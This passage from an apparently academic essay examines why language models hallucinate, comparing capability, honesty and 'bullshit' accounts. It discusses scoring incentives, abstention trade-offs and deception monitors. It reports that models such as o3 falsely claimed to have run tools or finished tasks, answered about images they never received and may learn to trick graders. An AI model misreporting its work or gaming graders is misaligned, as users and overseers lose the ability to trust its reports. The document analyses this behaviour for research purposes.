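Some of the assumptions favor a low error rate. Real training text contains errors, and users ask questions in different proportions from those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect both differences to raise the error rate. The conclusion depends more on the assumptions that the facts follow no pattern and that δ is small.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) examines what happens when facts do follow a pattern. Nobody can work out from general rules that *The Shining* came out in 1977, but a model can learn to compare two decimal numbers it has never seen together. Scientific facts fall between these two cases. The team trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it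 exactly matched a result from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models made more discoveries when a larger share of their training facts appeared only once.

The gaps in a training set that lead a model to state false birthdays can also lead it to correct predictions in a field that has structure. The rule about single mentions therefore applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, not to knowledge in general. In the team's mathematical account, errors accompany the discoveries. If every plausible candidate has an even chance of being true, a model should produce one false candidate for each true one. This supports the capability view, because the model generates both in the same way and only a later test separates them.

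Requiring δ to be small is a weak form of calibration that concerns the text a model writes, not the confidence it reports. A base model, which has only been pretrained, should have a small δ. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the training text, and if δ were not zero, the model could improve its score by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

### Why the proof does not rule out abstention

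The bound does not force errors on a model with a large δ. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its δ is large because it is a poor imitation of its training text, where people who mention a birthday usually state it.

The proof therefore explains why base models hallucinate, but it does not show that a chatbot must keep hallucinating after post-training. Kalai and colleagues say that a well-aligned model should not hallucinate and so should be badly calibrated in this sense. Such a model could still report accurate percentages for its confidence. They blame the persistence of hallucination largely on tests that reward guessing, and do not consider it an inherent defect of language models.

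Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue for stronger limits that don't require the model to be calibrated. They prove that a model which gives any probability to statements outside its training text will very probably produce some false ones, and that more training text alone won't prevent this. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them will be false because true statements are rare, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no way to pick the true ones.

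The result depends on an unusual definition of a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava also accept that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce its errors.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no computable model can avoid hallucination. One of their proofs uses the halting problem, which is that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. But the model in that proof can only answer yes or no. If it could also say "I don't know", it could leave the hard cases unanswered and say nothing false. The proof therefore supports the much weaker conclusion that no model can answer every question correctly.

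### The discrimination gap

A model that doesn't know an answer can still avoid an error if it recognises this and abstains. The proof about birthdays does not show that such recognition is difficult. To show how tight their bound is, Kalai and colleagues use a model that memorises every birthday in its training text and, for everyone else, spreads its guesses evenly over the possible dates, so one could tell from its probabilities exactly which answers were guesses.

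Real models do not cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones, a shortfall that Yona and colleagues call a discrimination gap. They give an AUROC range of 0.70 to 0.85, based on several studies. Farquhar and colleagues found an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, using a method that compares the meanings of repeated answers. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions in another study, and GPT-4o-mini only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

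These figures matter because, in a simulation by Yona and colleagues, abstaining to avoid wrong answers also meant withholding right ones. The simulation used 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, and gave each a random confidence score. Right answers averaged 0.64 and wrong answers 0.43, but the two groups overlapped heavily. About 41% of wrong answers scored above 0.5, and about 29% of right answers scored below it.

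They then recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which keeps the scores in order but adjusts them to match the share of answers that are right at each level. After this step, the overlap is the only remaining problem, so miscalibration can't explain the results. Finally, they raised the minimum score for keeping an answer and recorded how many right and wrong answers remained.

The table applies their results to 100 questions. If the model answered them all, it would get 75 right and 25 wrong. In each row, the model abstains on enough questions to leave only 5 wrong answers.

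| AUROC | Right answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 36 | 39 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 54 | 21 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.95 | More than 71 | Fewer than 4 | 5 | 20 |

At an AUROC of 0.71, 5 of the 41 answers the model gives (12%) are still wrong, because the 5% target is a share of all questions. To reduce errors to 5% of the answers it gives, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers, according to a calculation from the same score distributions. Developers who want a useful chatbot have a reason to accept more errors instead.

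In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and the researchers counted inconsistent pairs as abstentions. With Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, and right answers from 71% to 61%. With GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, and right answers from 49% to 42%.

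In both cases the check removed about two thirds of the errors and about a seventh of the right answers. As a yes-or-no signal, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77, well within the range Yona and colleagues report. The errors that survived are good evidence for the capability view, since the models repeated them and detected no inconsistency. The errors the check caught are harder for that view to explain, because inconsistency between the models' own answers was a warning sign. A supporter can reply that a model writing a single answer has no access to the other answer it might have given.

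### Whether the gap is permanent

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The simulation can't settle this, because it assumes an AUROC and calculates what would be lost at that level. Evidence from existing models also doesn't show what future ones could achieve. Yona and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that models do represent the truth internally and that researchers need better probes to find it, but they doubt that any such representation covers the whole range of obscure facts.

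They also point to results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while the more cautious ones gave fewer right answers. None combined high accuracy with few errors.

More recent results suggest that the gap may be narrowing. On the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. We can't tell from those figures how many right answers it withheld, because we don't know how many it would have got right if it had answered every question. If that were 70%, it would have withheld only 16% of its right answers while cutting its errors from 30% to 5%. The simulated model with an AUROC of 0.85 had to withhold 28% for a smaller reduction in errors.

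### Should a speaker who cannot tell say so?

Even if a model cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, it could admit that it cannot tell, as Elif did with the birthday. A model that is wrong a quarter of the time could attach a similar warning to everything it says.

Supporters of the capability view can answer that such a warning would be honest but almost useless, because it would not show users which answers to doubt. The model would sound as unsure about the capital of France as about an obscure birthday, like Yona and colleagues' example of a model that always reports 60% confidence. Users would have to check every answer or none, just as they would with a permanent notice under the chat window.

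A model needs a more specific signal to give a more specific warning. If it is highly confident in a false answer, it has no such signal, and stating the answer without a hedge accurately reflects its internal state. Yona and colleagues think that only more knowledge can remove these honest mistakes. Like Ben after he read the misprint, the model then breaks the knowledge norm but has a good excuse.

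The capability view can also partly explain why models state wrong answers without hedging. Base models learn from authoritative text that seldom expresses doubt. Someone who writes down a birthday usually knows it, and people who don't know it rarely publish a sentence saying so. A model can pick up this confident tone without hiding anything.

This defence is much weaker when the model's confidence is low. At the AUROCs that Yona and colleagues report, wrong answers tend to come with lower confidence, and the model's wording could reflect that. Kim and colleagues found that adding one instruction made models express doubt about most persistent errors. They tested only questions that the models had first got wrong, so the instruction may have produced just as much doubt about right answers. But a lack of knowledge does not explain why DeepSeek-V3 stated each of the three birthdays it gave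 without expressing doubt. Yona and colleagues themselves regard wording that matches a model's internal confidence as achievable, and call it a form of honesty.

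## The view that models hallucinate because they do not admit doubt

If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, that explains why it can't give the right date, but not why it gives a date at all. A person who didn't know could say "I don't know", or offer a guess and call it one. On the honesty view, a hallucination therefore combines a gap in the model's knowledge with an answer that gives no sign of the gap, and the omission is a separate fault even if the gap is unavoidable.

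This view does not require the model to believe its answer is false, because a guess not marked as one misleads the user about the model's grounds, even if the model has no opinion about the answer. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave are a clear case, since the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

Kalai and colleagues give another example from November 2025, when they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three wrong answers. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that the letters most commonly stand for "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange.

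Ignorance of the abbreviation doesn't fully explain these replies. Calling a meaning the most common one implies knowing how people use the term. Claude's phrase doesn't fit the letters, since none of its words begins with B. GPT-5 did add that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but that describes the abbreviation as ambiguous, when the problem was that the model didn't know it.

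Supporters of the capability view can attribute the confident phrasing to the training text, and this explains base models well. But developers use post-training partly to teach models to decline questions they can't answer, and supporters of the honesty view have to explain why this has only partly worked.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on the way developers test models. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

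Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The proof assumes only that abstaining earns nothing and that one of a finite number of possible answers is right. They illustrate the result with two imaginary models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B gets the higher score, so a developer who chooses by score will choose Model B even though it hallucinates.

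A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. A test designer who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds t can rearrange the formula to find the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. At exactly 75% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, the same as abstaining. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.2, and at 60% it is −0.6. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) A test can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer.

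Some human exams, including Indian entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers, but tests of language models rarely do. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a model can earn some points for admitting ignorance, but possibly fewer than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

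### Two models with similar accuracy

The SimpleQA results for OpenAI's small models o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, first published in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), show how much the scoring matters. The two models got similar shares of the questions right (24% and 22%), but o4-mini, the older model, hardly ever abstained and got 75% wrong, against 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The table shows their total scores per 100 questions under different penalties for wrong answers. A model that always abstained would score 0 in every row.

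| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

Answering more often gave o4-mini only 2 more right answers per 100 questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, and 49 more wrong ones. The older model, o4-mini, therefore scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1 point, even gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored better by never answering.

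These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess if unsure, the newer one became the more accurate, which shows that it had been abstaining on some questions it could have answered correctly.

OpenAI's larger models differed much less from each other. According to OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong, which leaves 5% for abstentions. Its predecessor, o3, got 54% right and 46% wrong, so it almost never abstained. gpt-5-thinking therefore seldom declined to answer, although the small model of the same generation often did.

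A similar contrast has since appeared between larger models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had the highest accuracy yet recorded on AA-Omniscience, 57%. The website Live in the Future reported that when it failed to give a right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten, which implies that it got well over a third of all the questions wrong. On the revised version of the test in October, Gemini 4 Carbon had about the same accuracy but got only about 5% of the questions wrong. The two versions may differ in difficulty, but a gap this large is hard to explain by a difference in knowledge when the models' accuracy is so close.

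Live in the Future goes too far when it concludes that the models with the highest scores are those most willing to bluff. Blind guesses at hard questions rarely succeed, so a model can't score 57% without knowing a great deal.

### Do models guess because of the scoring?

The arithmetic shows what a model would do if it maximised its test score, but not that real models guess for that reason. Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue instead that developers use the scores when they choose data and training methods and decide which models to release.

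Right-or-wrong grading can also affect models more directly, through reinforcement learning. An algorithm adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more reward, and the reward can depend on the same grading. OpenAI acknowledges that models may learn in this way to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their own reasoning indicates uncertainty. But base models already guess before post-training, so scoring can't explain how guessing began, though it can explain why guessing survives post-training or gets worse.

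Kalai and colleagues also tested whether models guess less when the prompt states how answers are scored. They asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 SimpleQA questions with and without the scoring in the prompt. The table gives the average score per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

| Model | Scoring not mentioned | Scoring stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
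| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored better when they were told the scoring rules, and they abstained more as the stated threshold rose. They had the same parametric knowledge in both conditions, so a lack of knowledge alone cannot explain the extra errors they made when they were not told the rules.

The results for higher penalties support the capability view more. With a penalty of 3 or 9, every model had a negative average score even though the prompt stated the rules, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The models were willing to abstain, but they still answered many questions on which their chance of being right was too low to justify answering.

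Guessing in an exam isn't dishonest in itself. Students and examiners both know that a blank earns nothing, so nobody takes an answer as an assurance that the student knows it. But the same guess misleads a user who asks a chatbot for a date they need. Kalai and colleagues describe language models as always being in exam mode. If so, the fault lies in guessing the same way in conversations, where people rely on what they are told.

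They propose stating the scoring within each test question, so that a model can learn from the instructions when to guess and when to abstain. They admit that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model that abstained only after reading about a penalty would still guess without saying so in ordinary use.

### Missing images and broken tools

A model that invents a birthday might have no sign that its information is poor. The capability view has more difficulty with cases where the gap is in the conversation itself. OpenAI tested several of its models on such cases:

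- **Missing images.** OpenAI took questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, and removed all the images.
- **Broken browsing tools.** The model had to search the web to answer, but its browsing tool did not work.
- **Impossible coding tasks.** The model received programming work that it could not complete, for instance because it lacked access to a network.

The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive. The figures for o3 and gpt-5-thinking come from the original GPT-5 system card, and those for the two later models come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The tests may have changed between the two documents, so comparisons across them are approximate.

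| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5.1-thinking | gpt-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing images | 87% | 9% | 34% | 89% with strict output rules, 54% with lenient ones |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

Someone who reads a value off a chart implies that they have seen the chart. When o3 answered a question about an image it had not received, its reply was misleading about whether the image had been sent, as well as about what the chart showed. More knowledge from training would not have helped, because the answer depended on the missing image.

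A defender of the capability view can say that o3 failed to notice the missing image, since nothing in the prompt indicated that it was missing and a model may be bad at noticing when something is absent. This argument is weaker for the browsing test, in which some tools returned error codes. The model then had a written record of the failed search, and it still gave a deceptive response 61% of the time.

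Strict output rules can also lead a model to answer instead of abstaining. Some of the prompts about missing images had such rules, such as an instruction to reply only with an integer, and OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 put following them ahead of abstaining. GPT-5.1 gave an answer in about 34% of cases under either strict or lenient rules, whereas GPT-5.2 did so in 89% of cases under strict rules and 54% under lenient ones. Strict rules explain only part of the increase, because the rate also rose by about 20 percentage points under lenient rules.

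When a user asks about an image that is missing and tells the model to output only an integer, the model cannot both follow the instruction and reply honestly. A model that outputs an integer is doing what the user literally asked, but the user wrote the instruction assuming the image was attached. A helpful person would break the format to say that the image was missing.

The rise in the coding figures from 18% to 26% also overstates any increase in false reports. It includes tasks where the request did not match the software GPT-5.2 was working on, and it tried to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI regards this as arguably benign, because the model made a genuine attempt and didn't falsely report success.

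Models did less well when they had to work out that a question had no good answer. AbstentionBench contains questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing necessary details. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have on this benchmark, compared with 44% for o3. This improvement is much smaller than the one on missing images, which suggests that it is easier to teach a model to admit that something is missing than to notice it.

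### False reports of actions

In 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it never took. OpenAI has confirmed that o3 sometimes did this, and that it also claimed to have finished tasks it had not and made up prior experiences.

Such claims are hard to explain as gaps in training data, because the evidence of whether a model ran a program is normally in the conversation itself. If the model had used a tool, the call and its result would appear in the text it was processing. A supporter of the capability view could still argue that the model was imitating human writers, who often mention running a program before they report its output. That would explain why the model produced the claim, but the model also had evidence that the claim was false.

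Rates in ordinary use are much lower than in these tests, which are designed to find failures. OpenAI's automated monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. In a later comparison of ordinary use, OpenAI reported 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1 when images were missing.

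The monitor's definition of deception covers fabricated facts and citations, false reports about tools, and final answers that sound more confident than the reasoning behind them. The last of these is close to guessing without saying so. On a test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The share of correct flags would be lower in ordinary traffic if deception is rarer there than in the test set.

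Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 showed some kinds of deception more often than GPT-5.4 and others less often. The newer model seemed to fabricate facts more often, although OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from conversations produced false alarms.

The same document shows that a more accurate model can still mislead people nearly as often. In conversations like those users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because each contained more claims.

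### Deception with and without a goal

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, count hallucination as a form of deception. They define deception as producing outputs that systematically cause or maintain false beliefs in the people who receive them. The definition doesn't refer to the model's own beliefs or intent, so they can avoid the question of whether a model has either.

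They then place deception on a scale according to how far it serves a goal. At one end is behavioural deception, in which misleading outputs are a side effect of training. Hallucination is their standard example. At the other end is strategic deception, which requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chooses the misleading output for this reason.

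Shi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may make the false claim to further a goal, such as keeping the user engaged. The chatbot's statement is the same in each case, but Shi and colleagues class only the last as strategic.

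The taxonomy also separates what an output misrepresents from how it does so. A model can fabricate a fact about the world, and it can also mislead people about its own certainty, either by expressing false confidence or by failing to mention a gap in its knowledge. A model that states a wrong birthday without hedging can do both, but most tests detect only the false date. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for fabrication, but only 18% test for omissions such as unstated uncertainty.

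This classification doesn't decide between capability and honesty, because behavioural deception includes both a model that lacks the information and one that has it but says something else. The definition would also cover a widely used reference book with many misprints, because the book systematically causes false beliefs even though its authors were sincere. Shi and colleagues describe their aim as operational, not philosophical, and the classification is useful for choosing a remedy. They expect better training signals and calibration to reduce behavioural deception, whereas strategic deception would require developers to constrain a model's objectives.

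OpenAI's definition is closer to the question of honesty, since it classes a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. This definition doesn't require intent either. A report of a web search that never took place would qualify, but a sincere error about a birthday would not.

### Does dishonesty need intent?

The obvious objection to the honesty view is that dishonesty requires an intent to deceive. If hallucination is a side effect of training, the model has no such intent, and calling it dishonest seems mistaken.

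There is some evidence that reasoning models sometimes intend to deceive. Halstead and Westover describe a type of request that often leads o3-mini, another OpenAI model, to claim it has done something beyond its abilities. In one example, the user asks for the result of some code and insists that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They say the chain of thought in such cases frequently reveals intentional deception. When a model writes no chain of thought, they say, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a bias towards pleasing the user or deliberate deception. Their cases involve difficult tasks, so they don't show that a model intends to deceive anyone when it invents a birthday.

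The honesty view does not depend on intent, however, because honesty requires more than not lying. Dev was at fault for stating a birthday as fact when he was only 30% sure of it, whether or not he meant to mislead anyone.

A model's general policy can also be at fault even when no single answer involves a decision to deceive. A delivery company, for example, might pay its call-centre staff a bonus for short calls. New employees find that callers hang up sooner if they hear a definite delivery date, so they get into the habit of naming one. Nobody intends to deceive customers, and the staff may never think about whether the dates are right. The practice is still dishonest, unlike an error in the delivery schedule, because the staff name dates to earn the bonus and would name them regardless of the schedule.

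This suggests that we can tell bluffing from a mistake by changing the speaker's incentives while keeping its information the same. If false answers then become less common, ignorance was not their only cause. The models that abstained more when told the penalty for errors partly meet this test, as do those that Kim and colleagues invited to say "I don't know". But a model may respond to such instructions because it has learned to follow them, so the test can identify a bluffing policy without showing that the model intends anything.

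Critics can reply that the example shifts the blame to the company, which chose the bonus. AI developers likewise choose what to reward, so they may be the ones who have fallen short of honesty. The critics seem right about responsibility, since a developer can change the reward and a model can't. But their reply doesn't settle whether the model's answers misrepresent its grounds for them, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to rely on those answers.

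The comparison with a stopped clock is harder to answer. The clock also misleads people, but nobody accuses it of bluffing, because it contains no information about whether it is right. The call-centre staff could have checked the schedule or said that they hadn't. A model that invents a birthday resembles them only if something in its internal state distinguishes that date from one it has learned. Without such a signal, the model has no doubt to admit and is simply unreliable, like the clock.

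## The view that models are indifferent to truth

Some philosophers think language models produce text without regard to truth. They compare models to call-centre staff who name a delivery date to end a call, without regard to the real schedule. Such staff are neither lying in the standard sense nor making an honest mistake. On this view, a model that invents a birthday is similarly neither trying to get the date right nor hiding its doubts.

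### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

The idea comes from Harry Frankfurt, who contrasted liars with bullshitters in *On Bullshit* (1988). Liars pay attention to the truth to avoid telling it, whereas bullshitters say whatever suits their purpose, true or false. In *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, Stokke and Fallis (2025) call this indifference to truth "alethic indifference".

One of Frankfurt's examples concerns Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. After having her tonsils out, she told Wittgenstein she felt like a dog that had been run over. By her account, he replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Pascal was not lying, since she really did feel bad. As Frankfurt interprets the story, Wittgenstein objected that she had not even tried to describe her feelings accurately.

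Bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and is objectionable only because of how it was made. He also thinks people can't avoid bullshitting when they have to talk about things they don't understand. Chatbots are often in this situation, since users ask them about almost everything.

Frankfurt adds that the one thing bullshitters must deceive people about is whether they are trying to tell the truth. But not all his examples fit this condition. When Pascal told Wittgenstein she felt like a dog that had been run over, she was probably just trying to speak colourfully, without wishing to mislead him about how such dogs feel.

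### The argument that chatbots bullshit

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) uses this mismatch to distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Both require a speaker who is indifferent to whether a statement is true.

- **Soft bullshit** involves no intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to.
- **Hard bullshit** also involves an intention to mislead the audience about this.

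Because a language model works by predicting likely next words, Hicks and colleagues infer that its purpose is to produce convincing text, not to convey information. They argue that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it cannot intend to tell the truth, and if it does have intentions, those will reflect that purpose. Either way, they conclude, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, so its output is at least soft bullshit.

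Proponents of this view accept that a model may be right more often than chance, because true sentences are often the most likely ones. Human bullshitters also say many true things, since this makes them more convincing.

A rock is also indifferent to truth, but it isn't a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like sincere claims. A calculator is a harder case for them. It has no intentions, and its display looks like a claim about the answer, but its results aren't bullshit because engineers built it to get sums right. A lack of intentions is therefore not enough to make output bullshit, and the argument depends on whether developers build chatbots to be accurate or only convincing.

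Hicks and colleagues regard soft bullshit as established but are more cautious about hard bullshit, because it requires intentions, and whether ChatGPT has them depends on disputed theories of mind. They suggest that training selects for certain behaviour, much as breeding does, and may thereby give a system something like goals. They also use Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires when this helps to predict its behaviour. If ChatGPT has a goal in either sense, they argue, it is to pass for a normal conversational partner, which misleads users about what it is doing.

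### True answers from the same process

Hicks and colleagues object to the word "hallucination" partly because it suggests that something unusual happens when a model is wrong. A model produces true and false answers in the same way, by predicting tokens. If that process is indifferent to truth, a true answer is no more honest than a false one, and DeepSeek-V3 would have been no more honest if it had happened to guess the right birthday.

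Proponents of the capability view also start from the fact that the same process produces true and false answers, but they conclude that the false ones are honest mistakes. The shared process doesn't settle which view is right, because people use the same memory when they remember something correctly and when they misremember it, and a sincere witness may do both. The answer depends on whether the process responds to the truth.

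In *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, Landes (2025) describes a friend who always claims to have slept less than he did. If he says he slept three hours, a listener who knows this habit can infer that he slept longer. But if he picks three because it sounds low, without any idea how long he slept, the listener learns nothing. Landes concludes that users should rely on chatbots only for things they can check themselves, such as whether a piece of code runs.

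This comparison understates how much a chatbot's answers reveal. Claude Fable 5.1 got most of the questions right on the revised AA-Omniscience test, so its answer to such a question is good evidence even if the user can't check it. Hicks and colleagues can still call the answer bullshit, because they allow that bullshit can be mostly true. But a user needs to know how reliable the chatbot's answers are, and the label then gives little information about that.

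### Whether a mindless system can be indifferent

Indifference is normally a state of mind, but Hicks and colleagues treat it as just the absence of concern, so a mindless system is automatically indifferent. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts this for the sake of argument but argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter must also say things, which usually requires an intention. When wind in the trees makes a "shhh" sound, it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. If a model doesn't say anything in this sense, it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

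Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't mention mental states. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it responds to a request for facts with a statement it hasn't assessed for truth. A model that only predicts the next word does this all the time. But developers can add a check, such as comparing a draft answer with reference texts before the user sees it, or passing a question about the distance between two cities to software that calculates it.

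In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time that John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It said that this happened in the summer of 1992, and that photographers were present and Major emerged soaked but smiling. When asked again a month later, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher thought it might have begun checking its answers, though she didn't know why the answer had changed. Further training might also have made the second answer more likely without adding any check, in which case it would still be bullshit by her definition.

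The check doesn't have to be reliable. A model that looks up a birthday on an unreliable website and repeats an error isn't bullshitting, just as Ben wasn't when he trusted a misprinted reference book. Under Fisher's definition, whether a model is bullshitting depends on the system and even on the particular answer, since a chatbot may search the web for one question and not for the next.

It is less clear what counts as assessing an answer for truth. Kalai and colleagues found that models could catch most of the errors by comparing two of their own answers, without any outside source. Consistent answers can still be false, but a method that catches so many errors seems to be partly sensitive to truth.

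### Training for accuracy

Developers train models to imitate text and also fine-tune them for correctness. According to Wyatt's *Output first*, the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan object that models fine-tuned this way appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* also objects that the charge of bullshit confuses human intent with the "accuracy-driven" nature of generative AI.

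"Accuracy-driven" is ambiguous, however. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting documents accurately, including any falsehoods they contain. Post-training gives the objection more support, because it often includes tasks that reward only correct answers.

In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that the critique based on Frankfurt has implausible implications, and draws on philosophical theories of function to explain what language models are for. One of these is Larry Wright's, which holds roughly that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. On this theory, if developers keep the versions of a model that answer correctly, answering correctly is part of the model's function. Hicks and colleagues cannot easily dismiss this reasoning, because they also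 infer ChatGPT's goals from the process that shaped it.

They could reply that caring about truth means wanting to avoid error as well as wanting to be right. Training that doesn't penalise wrong answers rewards only being right. It could give a model something like a concern for truth on questions it can answer, while leaving it indifferent on the ones it can't, which are the ones where it hallucinates.

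Gunkel and Coghlan also object that Hicks and colleagues count every output as bullshit. Wyatt gives two cases that illustrate the problem. In one, ChatGPT lists five articles that don't exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft and finds real flaws that the author had missed. It seems odd to call both responses bullshit.

Wyatt would instead judge the output by its usefulness. A statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. This separates the invented articles from the useful review. But it also makes Ben's answer bullshit, since a wrong date doesn't help anyone find a birthday. Wyatt's definition therefore can't separate an honest mistake from a fabrication, which is the distinction that matters most for the dispute about hallucination.

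### Training for approval

Chatbots also learn from human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that this model rates highly. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) blames this method for models' indifference to truth. Raters tend to prefer full and confident answers, so a chatbot can get a higher rating by sounding reliable than by admitting that it doesn't know.

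DeVilling calls this "structural indifference" because it results from what the training rewards and doesn't require the model to intend anything. For example, a chatbot with no access to tracking data might tell a customer that a package should arrive within three to five business days. DeVilling also describes a commercial model that gave the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 pm. The model retracted this when the user asked if it was sure and pointed out that it had no real-time access. DeVilling takes this to show that honesty requires prompting. But the user had already told the model that it lacked access, so it may only have been agreeing.

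DeVilling also argues that good calibration would not solve the problem, because a well-calibrated model can still state every answer as plain fact. DeVilling wants training to reward wording that is only as confident as the evidence justifies. To measure this, DeVilling proposes the ratio of expressed confidence to supporting evidence, which should be close to 1. How to measure the evidence remains an open problem.

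*The Polite Liar* is a conceptual paper with no experiments. DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth has no effect on the reward, since raters can mark down errors they notice. The argument is more convincing for errors that raters can't easily detect, such as a wrong birthday. Like test scoring, human approval can't explain why base models fabricate.

### Information that does not affect the answer

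Another objection to the view that models are indifferent to truth is that they contain information about what is true. Probes can often separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, which seems hard to explain if truth plays no part in how the model works.

But a bullshitter may know the truth. A car salesman might know which of his cars have faulty engines and still describe every one as reliable. He is indifferent to truth because his knowledge makes no difference to what he says. Similarly, a model could have an internal signal of truth and still be indifferent to truth, if it would have given the same answers without the signal. To refute the charge of indifference, critics need to show that the signal affects the answers.

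### Measuring indifference

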